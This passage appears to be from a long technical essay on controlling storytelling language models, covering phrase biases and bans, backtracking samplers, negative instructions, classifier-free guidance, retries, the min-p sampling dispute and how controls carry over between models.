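NovelAI's players could ban whole phrases or bias them up or down. To bias phrases, they sorted them into groups and gave each group a value. According to an unofficial guide to NovelAI, the values run from −2 to +2 and the strength grows faster towards the ends. These values are therefore not the b in the formula. The guide recommends staying between −0.1 and +0.1. A story can have up to 1,024 biases and 2,048 bans.

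Three options control when a bias applies:

- *Ensure Completion After Start* makes the model finish a phrase once it has written the first token. Without it, a bias towards "blue business suit" may produce blue lights and blue planets. With it, every "blue" turns into "blue business suit".
- *Unbias When Generated* removes the bias for the rest of the output once the phrase has appeared, so that one suit doesn't lead to five.
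- *When Entry Inactive* is for biases that belong to a lorebook entry. These normally apply while the entry is active, and this option reverses that.

With the last option, a player could attach a bias against "bees" to Ned's entry and have it apply only when Ned is absent. A bias can also belong to a category of entries and apply whenever any entry in that category is active. Switching biases on and off this way is crude, though, because an active entry's bias affects every line in the scene, whoever is speaking.

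In a tutorial on phrase bias, OccultSage used punctuation to control a story's pace. One group contained the full stop, two forms of the quotation mark and the line break. With a bias of −0.1, the model wrote two long paragraphs of description with a single word of dialogue. With a bias of +0.1, it wrote short lines of conversation and paragraphs of one or two sentences. The tutorial shows only one sample of each, but the difference is large. Every sentence has to end, so a small change in the probability of a full stop has many opportunities to take effect.

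Biases towards subjects worked less well. OccultSage set a bias of +0.43 for "rainbow", "girl", "pony", "unicorn" and "island". The story that came out has a girl whose ponytail hangs over her shoulder "like a rainbow waterfall", and later a narrator with a unicorn horn, but no island. The bias made the words more likely to appear but didn't specify how they should fit together, and "pony" partly came out as "ponytail".

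The right value also depends on the model. OccultSage advises dividing a bias made for Euterpe by ten before using it on Krake or Clio, where anything above 0.05 is usually too strong and can make the text loop.

NovelAI has a setting that bans square brackets to keep the model from imitating bracketed notes and lorebook entries. A ban suits this purpose unusually well because most stories have no other use for brackets, and the model can't replace them with a synonym. NovelAI suggests turning the ban off for role-playing games and scenarios that generate lists, where brackets may be wanted.

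### How bans go wrong

Most words are harder to ban than a bracket. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model whose vocabulary splits "catatonic" into "cat" and "atonic". Software that bans the word by its first token also bans every other word that starts with that token, including "cat" itself. Latitude had the same problem. For words of several tokens, it lowered the chance of the first token, and it acknowledged that this could block acceptable words.

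Software can instead block only the last token of a banned word, and only when the earlier tokens have just appeared. vLLM, a program for running models on servers, does this with its *logits process*. To ban "catatonic", it leaves "cat" available and blocks "atonic" only right after "cat". But by then the model has already written "Mara sat there, cat" and has to finish the word some other way, perhaps as "catlike" or a misspelling.

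Positive biases have a similar fault. OccultSage's example is "explosion", which NovelAI splits into "exp" and "losion". A bias towards the word also makes "losion" more likely after "exp" when the model would otherwise write "explain". The tutorial suggests adding a slight bias against "losion" to partly cancel the first bias. It also warns against using *Ensure Completion After Start* for any phrase with a common first token.

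A model can also respell a banned word, as GPT-3 did with " paris", and NovelAI warns its players about this. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18 outputs non-English words when logit_bias is set*, a developer asked GPT-4o to say "Hello World" and banned both of its tokens. The model wrote "hello, world!" The developer then banned those tokens too, including the comma and the exclamation mark, and the model wrote "Hello World" again with different tokens and extra spaces. This is an extreme case, because a model told to write a phrase is more likely to find a way around a ban than one that merely tends to use it. But Paech and colleagues cite machine translation research by Josef Jon and others in which models also got around bans by slightly changing a word's spelling or using a related form.

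Even a ban that works perfectly blocks only a word, and the model can express the same idea in other words. If the story so far makes it likely that Mara will cry, a ban on "cried" still allows "wept", "sobbed" and "tears ran down her face", just as a ban on "suddenly" allows "without warning". The unofficial NovelAI guide warns that careless bans can produce very strange wording.

### Going back and trying again

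Paech and colleagues wanted to remove "slop", the stock phrases that give away machine-written prose, such as a "voice barely above a whisper". A ban on the first token would remove "voice" from the whole story. Their sampler waits until the entire phrase has appeared, then goes back:

1. The model writes as usual, and the software keeps a record of the probabilities at each position.
2. After each token, the software checks whether the text now contains a banned phrase.
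3. If it does, the software deletes everything back to the start of the phrase.
4. It lowers the probability of the phrase's first token at that position.
5. It discards candidates that are far less likely than the best one, a rule known as min-p, and draws again.
6. If the same token comes up again, the software lets the phrase stand, to avoid an endless loop.

The formula for step 4 is

p_new = p_old × 10^(−10s)

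where s is the strength of the ban, from 0 to 1. In terms of logits, this is a bias of about −23 × s. At s = 0.2 it divides the probability by 100, and at s = 1 by ten billion.

Suppose the model has written "Mara answered, her voice barely above a whisper". The software goes back to "her", where the next word had a 60% probability of being "voice", 20% "eyes" and 10% "hands". At s = 0.2, the probability of "voice" falls to 0.6%. If min-p removes anything less than a tenth as likely as the best candidate, it now removes "voice", and the next word will probably be "eyes". The penalty applies only at this point in the story, so the model can still write "Her voice was steady" elsewhere.

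The same strength can still allow a listed word when the topic requires it. In the paper's example, a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving, and "tapestry" is on the list. After "The art of", "tapestry" has a probability of 0.99, and the next candidate, "mural", has 0.0005. At s = 0.2, the probability of "tapestry" falls to 0.0099, which is still about 20 times that of "mural". Min-p then removes "mural", so the model can still write "tapestry".

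To test this, Paech and colleagues gave the model prompts that required a banned phrase three times in a 500-word story. A strength of 0.4 worked best, removing about 90% of the listed phrases in ordinary writing while still allowing them when the prompt required them.

The software checks the text and not the tokens, so it catches a banned phrase whichever tokens the model uses to form it. It can also look for patterns. On a small Qwen model, a rule against sentences like "It's not X, it's Y" eliminated them. Synonyms and new misspellings still get through.

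Hobbyists had this kind of sampler before the paper came out. KoboldCpp, a program for running models on a home computer, added it in a release called the "shivers down your spine edition", after another stock phrase. Players could list up to 48 phrases to ban. Text appeared slightly late because the program had to hold back enough of it to delete the longest banned phrase. ExLlamaV2, which some users of control vectors also ran, could ban strings in a similar way.

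### Thousands of phrases at once

To find out which phrases to ban, Paech and colleagues generated 2,000 pieces of creative writing with each model and compared them with human text. Gemma 3 12B used the name "Elara" 85,513 times as often as people do. The ratio is this large partly because the name is so rare in human writing, but it also explains why readers notice the name. Overused phrases were similar among related models but differed between model families, so a player who changes models may need a new list.

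The main experiment used Gemma 3 12B with lists of 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 patterns and 1,000 outputs per condition. GPT-5 graded the writing out of 100, mainly for coherence, repetition and formatting. Without bans, the model scored 67.8. Ordinary token bans, with a bias of −100, damaged the text badly, and with 8,000 patterns the score fell to 28. The outputs were repetitive, misspelled and incoherent, as one would expect after banning thousands of common first tokens. The backtracking sampler removed every listed pattern, and the score rose slightly.

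A full-strength ban removes every banned phrase by design, so the more important result is that quality held up. However, only language models judged it, and Paech and colleagues ask for a repeat with human readers. They also didn't test a written instruction to avoid the phrases, which most players would try first.

Backtracking is slow because the model throws away part of its work each time. Tokens per second fell by 69% with 1,000 patterns and by 96% with 8,000, so the same text took about 3 and 25 times as long, respectively. These are worst cases, and a player with 48 phrases would have far fewer interruptions.

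A developer can avoid the delay by training the bans into the model. Each time the sampler goes back, it produces a training example that marks "Nadia", "Freya" or "Isolde" as better than "Elara" at that position. Paech and colleagues' method, final token preference optimization (FTPO), raises the alternatives' logits until they exceed the rejected token's by a set margin, and penalises changes to all other logits. They compare FTPO with direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard way to train a model on preferred and rejected answers, using the same examples.

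| Training | Patterns | Removed | Writing quality | Long stories | Variety of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100 |
| FTPO | 2,000 | 92% | 68.9 | 47.5 | 101 |
| FTPO | 4,000 | 90% | 67.3 | 49.4 | 98 |
| FTPO | 8,000 | 83% | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95 |
| DPO | 2,000 | 82% | 63.0 | 36.6 | 91 |
| DPO | 4,000 | 81% | 58.2 | 34.8 | 82 |
| DPO | 8,000 | 81% | 54.6 | 26.9 | 74 |

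Claude Sonnet 4 graded the long stories, which ran to about 30,000 tokens. DPO did the most damage on these, probably because repetition builds up over a long text, while FTPO left the scores roughly unchanged. FTPO worked about as well on Mistral Small 3.2, with a list of 1,000 patterns. On Llama 3.3 70B it removed only 66% of the banned patterns. That model was so easily damaged that Paech and colleagues trained only its output layer.

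With FTPO, the model wrote far fewer clichés, but the last column shows that its vocabulary didn't become more varied, which is a little disappointing. The phrases it used instead were apparently about as repetitive in wording. A reader might still prefer them, if only because they are less familiar.

### Asking the model not to

With an instruction-tuned model, a player can write "Do not use the word 'tapestry'" in the system prompt or the author's note. However, mentioning the word may make the model more likely to use it.

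Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with 2,500 prompts that each had an obvious one-word answer, such as "Paris" for the capital of France. The model answered each prompt 16 times with an instruction not to use that word. How often it disobeyed depended on how likely the word had been without the instruction. Where the original probability was below 20%, the word appeared in 5% of answers. Where it was 80% or more, it appeared in 44%. Rana summarises the trend as

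chance of disobeying = 1 / (1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76 × P))

where P is the original probability. Single prompts varied widely around this curve.

A bias lowers a word's odds by the same factor every time, but the instruction tended to work either very well or hardly at all. Among prompts where the word originally had a high probability, the instruction lowered that probability by an average of 90 percentage points when the model's most likely answer obeyed, and by 19 when it didn't. Rana points out that part of this gap follows from how obeying is defined, since a word has to remain likely to appear in the most likely answer.

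Naming the word usually lowered its probability or left it unchanged, but raised it in about one prompt in six (27% of those where the model disobeyed and 13% of those where it obeyed). The increases were most typical of words that were unlikely to begin with. The model disobeyed on only 62 of about 1,000 prompts in that group, but on those 62 the instruction raised the word's probability by an average of 41 percentage points.

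Rana found that the model paid more attention to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of failures, but also in 93% of successes, so this pattern doesn't explain the failures. Failures and successes differed only in the last few of the model's 28 layers.

*Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) describes a test closer to a story. Nine open models, several of them base models, received a topic, an instruction not to mention a certain word, and then up to 1,024 tokens of other text. The instruction made the forbidden word more likely. The effect was strongest when that text was about the same topic and weakest when it repeated what had come before. GPT-OSS-20B showed little or no effect.

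But the main measure compares the word's probability with its probability after the longest stretches of text, when the instruction is far away. Any recent mention of a word would probably make it more likely by that measure, whether or not "do not" came first. An author's note that reads "no dragons" would probably have this effect on a base model, because it still mentions dragons.

Rana suggests naming a category or describing what should happen instead, but didn't test either. A player tired of Mara's tears could write "Mara keeps her composure", which tells the model what to write without using the word "cry". For very likely words, Rana recommends checking the text after the model has written it, which is roughly what a backtracking sampler does.

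A one-word answer also gives the model only one opportunity to produce an unwanted word. If a word has a 0.1% chance of appearing at each of 1,000 positions in a story, it will appear at least once in 63% of stories. An instruction that halves the chance at every position still leaves the word in 39% of them.

Newer models are better at following instructions to avoid particular words or punctuation, though progress was slow. When OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in late 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would stop using em dashes if users told it not to, and called this a "small-but-happy win". Gizmodo noted that an apology OpenAI had ChatGPT write for overusing em dashes contained one.

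Instructions are unreliable, but they can forbid things that no list of tokens can describe. For example, "Nobody dies in this chapter" rules out a death however it is worded, but still allows a character to mention her father's funeral.

### Guidance away from a prompt

Classifier-free guidance, which can strengthen a story header, can also work against an idea. For this, the second of its two runs uses a negative prompt, which describes what the player doesn't want. The same formula can be written as a bias:

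new z = z + (γ − 1) × (z − z_negative)

The software calculates a separate bias for every token in the vocabulary and does so again at every position. Suppose the negative prompt is "[Mara's feelings: cheerful]" and γ is 1.5:

| Word | Ordinary logit | With negative prompt | Bias | Chance before | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| read | 2 | 2 | 0 | 67% | 69% |
| smiled | 1 | 2 | −0.5 | 24% | 15% |
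| cried | 0 | −1 | +0.5 | 9% | 15% |

The negative prompt makes "smiled" less likely, even though the player never mentioned smiling, because a cheerful Mara would smile more. "Laughed" and "hummed" would become less likely for the same reason. The unwanted mood appears only in the second run, whose text the model never continues, so the player avoids the risk of putting "cheerful" into the story's own context.

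*Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (Sanchez, Fan and colleagues, 2023) adapted classifier-free guidance from image generators to language models. Human raters preferred an assistant's guided answers 75% of the time at a guidance strength of 3. Guidance roughly doubles the computation, makes outputs less varied and makes them worse at high strengths.

Storytelling tools soon offered classifier-free guidance. NovelAI added it as an experimental setting, with a box for an "opposing prompt". SillyTavern has controls for it that work with NovelAI and with two programs for running models at home, text-generation-webui and TabbyAPI. SillyTavern's guide, *CFG*, by kingbri with Sanchez among the contributors, uses the example of a character called John who is supposed to be happy but keeps getting depressed. The negative prompt is "[John's feelings: sad, depressed]", and players can add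 a positive one. kingbri recommends starting at a strength of 1.5. At 1, guidance is off, and below 1 John gets sadder. In group chats, each character can have a separate strength.

In SillyTavern, both runs share the rest of the chat, so the difference between them comes mainly from the line about John's feelings, much as a steering vector comes from two texts that differ in one respect. In NovelAI, the second run contains only the opposing prompt. NovelAI recommends leaving that prompt empty, which exaggerates whatever distinguishes the player's story from the model's default prose. It acknowledges that comparing two unrelated contexts adds noise, and that a good setting can stop working when the player changes the context size or output length.

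Some of this noise comes from words that are unlikely in both runs. Suppose a word has a chance of one in a million in the story and one in a trillion under the negative prompt. The first is a million times as large, so at γ = 1.5 guidance multiplies the word's chance by about the square root of a million, to roughly one in a thousand. At γ = 3 it multiplies the chance by a trillion, and the word will probably come next in the story. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) describes a simple remedy, a threshold that rules out any token that is very unlikely under the ordinary prompt, however much guidance would raise its chance.

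## Retries, edits and the strength of the evidence

Notes, modules, vectors and biases all act before the player sees the text. Afterwards, the player can press retry for another output, correct a sentence by hand, or go back a few turns and start a second branch. Players used these options alongside every other control, so a report that an author's note worked also depends on how often the player pressed retry.

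### How much a choice contributes

A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options. Choosing among n equally likely outputs therefore supplies at most log₂ n bits. For eight outputs that is 3 bits, enough to answer three independent yes-or-no questions. For example, if half of all outputs are sad, half keep the letter closed and half leave Ned out, and these traits are independent, one output in eight has all three.

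These contributions add up to 60 bits over 20 turns. If only one output in eight is acceptable, the chance that the model writes 20 acceptable turns in a row without a retry is one in 8²⁰, or about one in a billion billion.

Typing a word supplies −log₂ p bits of information, where p is the probability the model gave that word. "She cried" had a 9% chance in the earliest example, so typing "cried" supplies about 3.5 bits, slightly more than the 3 bits from choosing one of eight whole paragraphs. Typing a name that the model gave a one-in-a-million chance supplies about 20 bits. Editing is therefore much quicker for players who know what they want, while retrying suits those who would recognise the right paragraph but couldn't write it.

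Researchers often have a model write n outputs and keep only the best, a procedure called best-of-n. To measure its effect they use the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of how much more likely the kept outputs are than they would be without selection:

divergence ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula uses the natural logarithm. It comes from giving every possible output a rank u from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Without selection, all ranks are equally likely. The rank of the best of n outputs has the density n × u^(n−1), and averaging the logarithm of that density gives log n − (n − 1)/n. If some outputs tie, the divergence is smaller, so the formula is an upper limit.

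| Outputs to choose from | Choice, in bits (log₂ n) | Best-of-n limit, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 8 | 3 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 5.2 |

The middle column gives the number of bits needed to identify the output the player chose. The last column measures how far the chosen text departs from the model's usual writing. This departure is small for the better of two outputs, which is often quite ordinary. By either measure, going from 8 outputs to 100 adds only about 3.5 bits, though the player has to read more than 12 times as much.

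A writer known as janus, who started on AI Dungeon in 2020, steered models almost entirely by choosing among their continuations, and built Loom, a program that displays the alternatives as a tree. janus produced the essay *Language Ex Machina* this way with code-davinci-002, an OpenAI base model, starting from a prompt that was little more than a heading and making occasional small edits. janus considers the essay's content mostly their own, "even though I wrote almost none of the words".

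The essay also contains invented quotations and links that don't work, which irritated several readers. Selection controls only the qualities the person choosing pays attention to, and janus had selected for interesting ideas rather than accurate references.

janus has published counts of selection bits with some texts, adding 2 bits for each choice among four. Such a count can leave out a lot of work if it covers only the surviving branch. Suppose a writer makes two choices among four, tries hundreds of continuations further on, dislikes them all and publishes the early version. The published text contains 4 bits of selection, but the writer chose it over hundreds of alternatives.

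### Why retries flatter a note

Suppose that without a note, one output in ten is sad, and that an author's note raises this to one in four. The table gives the chance of getting at least one sad output:

| Sad outputs | One try | Up to 4 tries | Up to 8 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (no note) | 10% | 34% | 57% |
| 25% (with note) | 25% | 68% | 90% |

The note fails three times out of four, yet a player who retries up to seven times per turn will get a sad scene on nine turns out of ten. If the player forgets the retries, the note will seem reliable. Keeping a tally of them would give a fair measure of the note's strength, because it takes an average of ten outputs to get a sad one without the note and four with it.

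A note that does nothing can appear to work. If a quarter of outputs are sad anyway, and 100 players each try a useless note meant to make the story sad once, about 25 will get a sad output. Those players are the most likely to recommend the note on a forum.

Choosing among several outputs can make the model itself seem to improve. After janus built an interface that showed up to a dozen AI Dungeon outputs side by side, the stories became so much better that janus was at times almost convinced the company had changed the model, though it hadn't.

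Retries also have a lasting effect, because whatever the player keeps becomes part of the context. If the player keeps only sad outputs for ten turns, the model has ten sad passages to continue from and would probably write another without any note. janus gives this as a reason for being strict about what to keep, since weak text left in *Language Ex Machina* "would adversely affect further generations". Menon and colleagues found a harmful version of the same effect, in which models that inherited another model's bad trades kept making them.

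As a story gets longer, players may give a note more credit for effects that come from the text they have kept. To test a note that asks for a sad tone, a player could delete it and regenerate the latest paragraph ten times. If the results are still sad, the note is no longer needed, though it may have helped to produce the earlier passages.

### When every retry looks alike

Choosing among eight outputs supplies 3 bits of information only if the outputs differ. If a model opens the scene the same way 90% of the time, there is a 43% chance that all eight attempts will open that way, leaving the player nothing to choose between.

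Instruction-tuned models are more prone to this. Training on people's preferences makes the outputs they rated highly more likely and the rest less likely. The company's labelers have, in a sense, already done some of the selecting that a player does by pressing retry. That helps anyone who wants one good answer, but it leaves a storyteller with less to choose from. janus worked almost exclusively with base models, which haven't had this training. Wong's (2026) Berkeley dissertation, *Mitigating Post-Training Effects on Generative Diversity in Language Models*, is about reducing this loss of variety.

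NovelAI claims that retries with Xialong, its 2026 model, give really different results. This would be easy to test because the company also offers GLM-4.6, the model Xialong is based on. Someone could give both models the same story at the same temperature, generate 100 continuations with each, and compare how many different things happen in each set.

Variety alone would not be enough, since raising the temperature makes any model's output more varied and eventually incoherent. People also find it hard to judge variety separately from quality. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (2020) reports that people gave varied but badly written sets of responses low scores for variety. To counter this, the researchers had people rate the quality of one response first and then told them to ignore quality. People also found sets of more than ten responses difficult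 to rate. A player who finds Xialong's retries more varied may partly be noticing that they are better written.

### What the players were in a position to learn

Most players' tests did not compare output with and without the control, and the person judging the output knew which setting had produced it. The models also changed. NovelAI released Sigurd on 16 June 2021, updated it the next day, and released a third version on 28 June and a fourth in November, so a guide written in mid-June could be out of date within two weeks.

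On the other hand, players spent a great deal of time with these systems. If each of the 100,000 people who tried AI Dungeon in its first week played for only an hour, that adds up to more than 11 years of play. Many stories ran for hundreds of turns, while the experiments on drift stopped after eight rounds, 28 turns or, at most, about a hundred turns.

Players' experience is good evidence of what can happen, since one clear example is enough to prove that an author's note can leak into the story, that "Ned" matches "opened", or that a bias towards "explosion" can damage "explain". Players found many such faults, and explanations based on tokens and sampling support their findings. Their experience is much less useful for finding out how often something happens or whether one setting is better than another, so it gives weaker support to advice such as placing a note three lines from the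 end or training a module for 3,000 steps. As valahraban, who archived many of the players' essays, rightly warned, specialists might find some of them inaccurate, but the essays are probably more accurate about faults than about the best settings.

### Min-p: a hobbyist's method under examination

Min-p sampling, the rule that Antislop's sampler uses to discard unlikely words, is one of the few hobbyist inventions that researchers have tested and then debated in detail. Andrew Baker devised it, tested it and shared it with other hobbyists. According to *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024), it began as a "passion project" to see whether small open models could write varied and interesting stories.

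Before drawing a token, the software discards every candidate whose probability is below

threshold = p_base × probability of the most likely token

Suppose the five most likely tokens have probabilities of 80%, 7%, 3%, 2% and 1%. With p_base at 0.1, the threshold is 8% and only the first token meets it. If the most likely token had only a 10% chance, the threshold would be 1% and many more would meet it. The usual alternative, top-p, keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a fixed total. With a total of 90%, it would keep the first three.

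The difference matters most at high temperatures, which spread probability over unlikely words. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a sentence about rainbows that should continue with "light". At a temperature of 3, the chance of "light" falls from 98% to 34%. Top-p raises it only to 38%, while min-p raises it to 81% and leaves "sunlight" as the only other option.

They then measured how many school mathematics problems Mistral 7B solved with each method:

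| Temperature | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-p | 36.1% | 27.7% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Min-p | 35.2% | 30.9% | 18.4% | 6.2% |

With no randomness, the model solved 39.4% of the problems. Min-p therefore didn't make it better at mathematics, but it made accuracy fall much more slowly as the temperature rose. A temperature of 1.5 is unnecessary for arithmetic, but a storyteller might want it for more varied retries.

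For the human study, Llama 3 70B wrote stories in response to "Write me a creative story?" Of 70 people recruited, 54 passed the attention checks. They read three stories for each setting and rated the set from 1 to 10 for quality and for variety. These are the average scores with the thresholds meant to allow more variety:

| Temperature | Rating | No truncation | Top-p | Min-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
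| 1 | Quality | 7.96 | 7.67 | 8.02 |
| 1 | Variety | 7.66 | 7.04 | 7.74 |
| 2 | Quality | 7.85 | 7.75 | 7.98 |
| 2 | Variety | 7.57 | 7.66 | 7.96 |
| 3 | Quality | 6.83 | 7.11 | 7.57 |
| 3 | Variety | 7.43 | 7.49 | 7.66 |

The min-p paper was the 18th-highest-scoring submission to ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference, which selected it for a talk. In *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) then went through the data and concluded that the evidence did not support the paper's claims.

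The original paper omitted the "no truncation" column, although it made up a third of the scores collected. It also combined all the settings in a single statistical test, including a low-variety setting in which top-p kept so few words that readers rated the variety of its stories at around 2 out of 10. Those ratings lowered top-p's average.

Schaeffer and colleagues instead ran 12 separate tests on the high-variety settings, one for each combination of temperature, rating and rival method. Min-p did significantly better in five. But with 12 independent tests at the usual 5% level, there is a 46% chance of at least one false positive. They therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. The only result that remained significant was that, at a temperature of 3, min-p's stories were better than those written without truncation.

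The correction is strict, and min-p has the highest average in all six rows of the table. The results are therefore compatible with a small advantage, but the study was poorly designed to detect one. All the participants read the same three stories per setting, so adding readers could not make up for the small number of stories. The variety scale ran from "Uninteresting" to "Diverse", so a dull but varied set had no obvious place on it.

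Schaeffer and colleagues also tested the mathematics result, using about 6,000 hours on Nvidia A100 chips. They tried 31 temperatures and six thresholds for each truncation method, on base and instruction-tuned models from several families. When they tried the same number of settings for every method and kept each method's best score, the methods performed about the same. With a second prompt format, min-p did better on 2 of 12 models.

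Comparing each method's best score doesn't show a player which one to use at a temperature of 1.5. Accuracy in mathematics tends to be highest at low temperatures, where min-p and top-p hardly change anything, so the best scores would tend to be tied. Nguyen and colleagues ran a more relevant test, which measured Mistral 7B's accuracy and the variety of its correct solutions at 20 settings per method. Min-p generally achieved a better combination of the two, but the test covered only one small model solving school problems.

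For creative writing, the original paper used GPT-4 Turbo to compare min-p stories with stories written by ordinary sampling. Min-p's best setting won 56.5% of comparisons, with a margin of error of 3.7 points. The same setting with a different random seed won 52.9%, too close to 50% to rule out a tie. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the paper had tried about twice as many settings for min-p as for top-p, and about ten times as many as for ordinary sampling. In one table, it had reported the higher of two scores for min-p and the lower of two for top-p.

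Reporting only the best of many settings makes a method look better than it is, just as pressing retry and keeping the best output does. In a blog post that shares the critique's title, Schaeffer (2025) says the project began with a Stanford student who had spent three months trying to improve on min-p. He came away feeling that all the samplers were roughly the same and that he could make any of them win by choosing which results to present.

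In response, Nguyen and colleagues added the missing scores and withdrew a claim that 54,000 software repositories used min-p. The figure came from a search with many false positives. One reviewer had called it "very impressive", although popularity shows only that people have access to a method or like it. The paper's final version instead lists programs that offer min-p, including SillyTavern and KoboldCpp.

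Nguyen and colleagues also ran a second human study, with complete stories and different software. The first study's software had applied temperature after discarding unlikely words, which weakens the effect of any truncation method. Nguyen and colleagues say the new study reinforced their findings. Schaeffer and colleagues say the same data show that min-p beat the other methods only at settings where it scored lower than it did at others. A player who wants the best story could therefore use a lower temperature.

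Both sides' data suggest that min-p limits the damage at high temperatures, but neither side's data establish that it improves stories at ordinary ones. Even the protection at high temperatures is limited, and *Min-k Sampling*, by Ding, Li and colleagues, counts min-p among the methods that remain extremely sensitive to temperature. The hobbyists had found a method with a real effect, but several years of use and a prominent paper had not settled how much it helps.

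### Measuring the target and the side effects

Even a fair comparison can measure too little. If readers only say whether a scene is sad, a note that makes it sad and also removes all the dialogue gets full marks. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* deals with this by scoring a text on several qualities at once and separating three quantities:

- Steering error is the distance between the text the user asked for and the text the model produced.
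- Miscalibration is going too far or not far enough in the requested direction.
- Side effects are changes in qualities that the user didn't ask to change.

Suppose a scene scores 2 for sadness and 5 for formality, and Mara's player wants a sadness of 6 with no change in formality. The model's new version scores 5 for sadness and 9 for formality. Sadness rose by 3 of the 4 points requested, but formality also rose by 4. The steering error, which is the new version's distance from the target, is √(1² + 4²), or about 4.1, compared with 4 for the original scene. A reader asked only about sadness would have called the new version a success, even though it is slightly further from what the player wanted.

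The study expresses side effects as a proportion of the total change, where 0 means that all of the change was in the requested direction and 1 means that none of it was. In the example, the total change is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the proportion is 4/5, or 0.8. The study found severe side effects, with proportions skewed towards 1, and these persisted even in model families where steering error and miscalibration improved.

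The choice of starting texts and requests matters too. Formal writing is often hard to read, so a model asked only to make a text more formal may also make it harder to read. The study therefore separated requests to move both qualities in the same direction from requests to move them in opposite directions. A storyteller could run a similar test by asking for a scene that is sad but fast, since a note that works only on slow, sad scenes may just be producing the usual combination.

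In a blind comparison of continuations with and without an author's note, raters should score sadness and also a few qualities that the note shouldn't change. The model version and sampling settings would have to stay fixed, and the first output would have to count every time, with no retries. If the player wanted to compare several wordings, it would be best to choose the best one on some scenes and score it on others, as *AxBench* did with steering strengths.

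The number of outputs matters more than players probably assumed. The note that raises the share of sad outputs from 10% to 25% has a large effect, but with ten outputs of each kind, the version without the note would still produce at least as many sad outputs 27% of the time. With 100 of each, that would happen less than 1% of the time. Someone running a model at home could generate 200 paragraphs overnight, but reading and rating them is much less enjoyable than playing.

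## Which controls survive a change of model

A player who has tested an author's note on 200 paragraphs knows how well it works on one model. NovelAI has offered at least nine storytelling models since 2021, and with each new one players had to find out which of their notes, lists and settings still worked. A new model or service may reject a control, or it may accept the control and respond differently, which is harder to notice.

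| Control | What a player can keep | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Author's note, memory, lorebook entries | The text | The effect varies with the model |
| Lorebook keys | The keys | The new program may search more or less of the story |
| Story header | The text | It works best on models trained with headers |
| System prompt | The text | The model must have learned to follow one |
| Prefilled reply | The text | The service has to accept it |
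| Bans stored as text | The list | Each model has its own clichés |
| Bans stored as token numbers | Nothing, unless the tokenizer is the same | The numbers stand for other tokens |
| Phrase biases | The words | The strength needs adjusting |
| Temperature, min-p and similar settings | The numbers | The best values vary, and some services reject them |
| Soft prompt or style module | The file, on some models with the same base | Other models need a new one |
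| Steering vector | The file, on closely related models | Other models need a conversion or a new vector |
| Retries and edits | The method | Retries may differ less from each other |

### Text, token numbers and settings

Text can be reused with any language model, but Sclar and colleagues found that a format that works well with one model may work badly with another. Lorebook keys are safer because the software searches for them without involving the model. A key will match the same words after the change as before, including mistaken matches such as "Ned" in "opened".

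A lorebook budget set in tokens can hold less text after a change of model, though. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), the tokenizer introduced with Claude Opus 4.7 turns the same text into roughly 30% more tokens than earlier tokenizers did.

NovelAI accepts biases and bans either as text or as token numbers, and warns that the numbers are "tokenizer specific". Suppose number 4,210 stands for " tapestry" in one tokenizer and " bees" in another. After a switch from the first to the second, a ban on 4,210 would block " bees" instead of " tapestry", without any error message. When NovelAI built Erato in 2024, it experimented with its own tokenizer but kept the one from Llama 3, which fits more text into the same number of tokens. Players gained room for their stories, but lists of token numbers made for earlier NovelAI models no longer matched.

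A ban stored as text avoids this, because the software can look up the right tokens for each model. The strength of a bias is harder to carry over. NovelAI describes Krake as much more sensitive than its other models, which fits OccultSage's advice to divide biases by ten. Even a plain logit bias can stop working if the new model is almost certain to write the word.

Repetition penalties also depend on the tokenizer. NovelAI's *Slider Settings* explains that writing "intercom" makes "interchange" less likely, because both begin with the token " inter". The penalty would not have this side effect with a tokenizer that stored each word whole. NovelAI supplies a separate collection of default sampling settings for each model, which is probably a better starting point than settings copied from an old model.

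### Moving a soft prompt

The effect of a soft prompt's vectors depends on the model's weights. Vectors made for a model that represents each token as 4,096 numbers don't fit a model that uses 5,120. Even when the vectors fit, those that made one model write gothic prose may do nothing useful in another.

Fine-tuning usually changes a model much less than replacing it does. The *Soft Prompt Guide* therefore suggests training a soft prompt on a base model, so that it works on several models fine-tuned from that base. A player could train one on OPT-6B and use it with Nerys, or train one on GPT-J and use it with Pygmalion. The guide doesn't compare the result with a soft prompt trained directly on the fine-tuned model, so it is unclear how much less effective the reused prompt is.

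A file made for one model may not work with another, even if both share a base model. Sigurd and Pygmalion both come from GPT-J, but according to the guide, which gives no reason, KoboldAI users can't use NovelAI's modules. The obstacle could be NovelAI's fine-tuning or simply its file format.

Another option is to turn the soft prompt into words. *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* (2026) presents a model that does this for soft prompts trained on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Every other base model would need its own translator, which would need training only once. The paper assumes, without testing this, that its translator would fail on soft prompts trained on other models, because soft prompts do not normally transfer between models.

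Putting a soft prompt into words seems to lose information. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) compared two ways of carrying soft prompts to another version of a model that interprets both images and text. One moved the vectors unchanged, and the other moved a description of them in ordinary language. The vectors did better on 18 of 20 image collections. Their average advantage was 2.3 points of mean average precision, a score out of 100 for finding objects in pictures, and the largest was 9.9. On the other two collections, scores were below 4, so there was little for either method to preserve.

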